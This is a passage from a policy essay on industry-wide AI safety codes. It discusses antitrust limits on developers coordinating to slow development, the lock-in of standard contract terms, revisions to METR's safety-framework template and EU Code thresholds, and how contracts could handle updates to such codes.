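The leading developers can reply that outsiders don't know what is workable. The people who run a model know how long a test takes and how many harmless requests a filter blocks. Hassabis also argued that testing on the scale he had in mind would need money for top technical staff and a lot of computing power, and that most of this would have to come from the industry.

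Drafters need that knowledge, but developers can supply it without having the final say, as they did when they commented on the EU Code. Developers also have a reason to call anything inconvenient unworkable. Gomez has a commercial interest in the dispute, though Cohere's signatures on the EU Code and the Paris call suggest that he doesn't object to every shared text. Once the new body publishes its standards, the easiest way to check the charge will be to look for duties that its founders don't yet meet. The charge would be stronger if the standards required an audit that costs small competitors a lot and changes nothing at OpenAI, and weaker if they included a requirement that made all three founders delay a release.

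### How far can competitors agree?

Competitors that write a code together also risk breaking antitrust law. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen one of them. A town that wanted a bridge had to pick a firm by reputation before negotiating a price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public.

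The Court didn't deny that bad engineering is dangerous, but it ruled that the society could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful, because Congress had chosen competition when it passed the antitrust laws. The ban also applied to every project, however simple. The Court still left room for ethical rules that regulate and promote competition.

An agreement among AI developers to slow down would be uncomfortably similar to the engineers' ban. The usual argument for such an agreement is that competition pushes companies to release models before they are safe. The engineers lost with much the same argument about bridges.

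On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (also called SpaceXAI) expressed support the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services filed a complaint six days later. They claim the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They may struggle to prove that a few public statements of support amount to an agreement.

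Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2026).

American officials mostly doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that said companies could share technical details of cyberattacks with little antitrust risk if they avoided subjects such as prices and output. The Mondaq article warns that the statement doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate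 the pace of development or the timing of releases. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that question.

The antitrust risk depends on the clause. Suppose three developers write a code together. If they define "release" the same way, each can still release what it likes, and few antitrust lawyers would worry. If they all promise 20 days of outside testing, every product arrives a little later, but the companies still compete on price and quality. If they promise that none of them will train a larger model until the others agree, they directly restrict what they produce. They would need a much stronger defence for that clause, or a statute that allowed it.

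This gives outside authors an advantage regardless of how well they draft. If METR writes a text and each developer decides by itself to adopt it, the developers have made no agreement with each other. They lose that protection if they first agree among themselves that they will all adopt the text.

Government approval gives companies only limited protection from antitrust suits. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the Accord's line about regular meetings might serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. The line may make federal officials less likely to sue, but the Accord is not a statute, and a private plaintiff can bring an antitrust case even when the government would prefer to leave the companies alone.

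### A clause that outlived its purpose

Network benefits can keep a standard term in use even when people would prefer another. In *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, Gulati and Choi (2004) tested this on government bonds issued between 1995 and early 2004.

A government that can't repay its debts usually asks investors to swap their bonds for new ones that pay less. Many bonds allowed a change to the payment terms only if every investor agreed, so anyone could refuse the swap and demand full payment. Governments weakened this protection with a technique called an exit consent. Suppose 100 investors hold equal shares of a bond and 80 accept the swap. The 80 can't reduce what the government owes the other 20, but before they hand over their old bonds, they can vote to change other terms, for example by ending the bond's stock exchange listing. That makes the old bond harder to sell, which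 gives the other 20 more reason to accept the swap.

Ecuador's use of exit consents in 2000 showed that the clause offered less protection than people had assumed. Gulati and Choi found that governments and investors did not significantly change their contracts at first, but later made a large shift to collective action clauses, which let a specified majority change the payment terms for everyone. Mexico issued a well-known bond of this kind in New York in early 2003, about two and a half years after Ecuador's swap. Lawyers who handled many government bonds drove the change.

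Gulati and Choi see this as evidence that standardisation can lead parties to adopt a term they don't prefer. Preferences may also have changed, since they attribute the shift partly to what governments and investors learned about changing bonds without unanimous consent. Either way, experts had to show that the old wording had failed, and then experienced lawyers had to move their clients to new wording.

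AI developers currently have the opposite problem. They rarely share wording, and they rewrite their own frameworks freely. A shared text would be harder to weaken quietly, so a little lock-in might be welcome, but a successful code would also be harder to fix. If forty companies had promised to test models "before release" and their auditors had built checklists around that phrase, they might have kept it for years after the Hugging Face attack exposed the gap. A code's sponsor would do well to start with the few law firms and auditors that advise many developers.

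### Three versions of one template

METR's template changed a great deal during 2025. An early version followed the third draft of the EU Code. METR revised the template in August, after the final Code appeared, and again in November.

In the early version, METR set its cyber tier at attacks with the "sophistication and scale typically associated with nation-state cyber operations". It named some public benchmarks, but warned that their scores didn't clearly translate into real-world harm, and gave no other way to measure this. In August METR dropped the comparison to nation-states, referred instead to "damaging cyberattacks", and added the eight-hour test. A developer that had copied the earlier text might therefore have missed a model that the August text would have covered.

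Some revisions loosened the template's requirements. The early version required independent verification for high-stakes decisions, whereas in the August version outside assessment only "may inform decisions". The security level for models that can automate AI research dropped from above SL4 on RAND's scale to SL3 in August, then rose to SL4 in November. METR was also redefining that tier, so a lower security level partly reflected a less capable model. But a reader who knew only that a company "uses METR's template" would not know which of the three levels it had promised.

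The eight-hour cyber test soon became outdated. By May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported that models could complete a simulated attack that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. The institute's test differs from METR's, and a single simulation may be unusually easy to automate, but the result suggests that the best models had passed METR's eight-hour threshold within nine months of the August version. A developer still using the August text would then have needed the higher tier that METR added in November.

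### How the EU Code changes

The chairs asked the Commission to review the safety chapter on a regular schedule, "such as every 2 years", so that companies could plan for changes. A two-year schedule would put the first review in July 2027. The chairs wanted the AI Office to provide guidance between reviews, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. The July 2025 text still appears to be the only final version.

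Two years is a long time to leave a number in an AI safety code unchanged. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubled every four months, a rate invented for illustration, the best models would go from eight-hour tasks to 512-hour tasks in that time. David Robinson, who recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026) that companies now measure the time between model generations in weeks.

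The Code's drafters reduced this danger by leaving most numbers to the companies. Under Measure 1.3, each signatory must keep its own framework up to date, give every new version a number and a date, and explain in a changelog what it changed and why. It must also reassess the framework if it has reason to think it is no longer adequate. The shared duty to be "state-of-the-art" changes as the field advances, without redrafting, and under a recital the whole chapter is to be interpreted in light of its purpose because AI changes so fast. The common text can therefore last longer, but signatories must do more of the updating themselves.

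The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, which the drafters didn't choose, may also go out of date. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years, and they asked the Commission to raise it or find a better measure.

### Who bears the risk of a change?

Suppose a developer signed a contract in September 2025 promising a customer to follow METR's template. The contract could name the August version, refer to the template "as updated from time to time", or set dates for the two sides to review it.

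If the contract names the August version, the developer knows exactly what it has promised, but the promise may soon be useless to the customer. With the automatic wording, the developer's duties would have changed in November without either side having a vote. The developer would have owed SL4 security for its AI research tier, and METR had warned in an early draft that measures above that level "have not yet been developed". The customer would also have lost something, because the same revision raised the threshold for that tier from eight hours to 40.

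| Method | Risk to the developer | Risk to customers and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Its top tier falls behind its own models | The promise stays the same while the danger grows |
| Automatic update | A sponsor adds duties that it can't meet | A sponsor weakens a term they relied on |
| Scheduled review | It follows outdated terms until the next date | The same, and the developer may bargain for weaker terms |

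Automatic updates are even riskier if a state can enforce them. If a large developer writes "we follow the latest version" into its published framework, California might expect it to comply with a text it hasn't read. Any developer that accepts automatic updates must also trust the code's sponsor, and a small competitor might reasonably refuse to let a body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rewrite its obligations.

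Australia's government has proposed a duty that avoids some of this. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that frontier developers would have to "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change". The government hasn't published a draft law, so it's unclear whether a company could respond by explaining why it disagreed.

A sponsor could also update different parts of a code at different speeds. Definitions and reporting deadlines can probably wait two years for a review, but capability thresholds need revising sooner. The sponsor could keep the thresholds in a separate annex, revise it every six months and give 90 days' notice of each change. A developer that wanted to keep an old threshold would have to publish its reasons, as British companies do when they depart from their governance code. The sponsor would need people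 who could judge twice a year what the newest models can do. METR has such people but gives its template away, so someone else would have to pay for their time.
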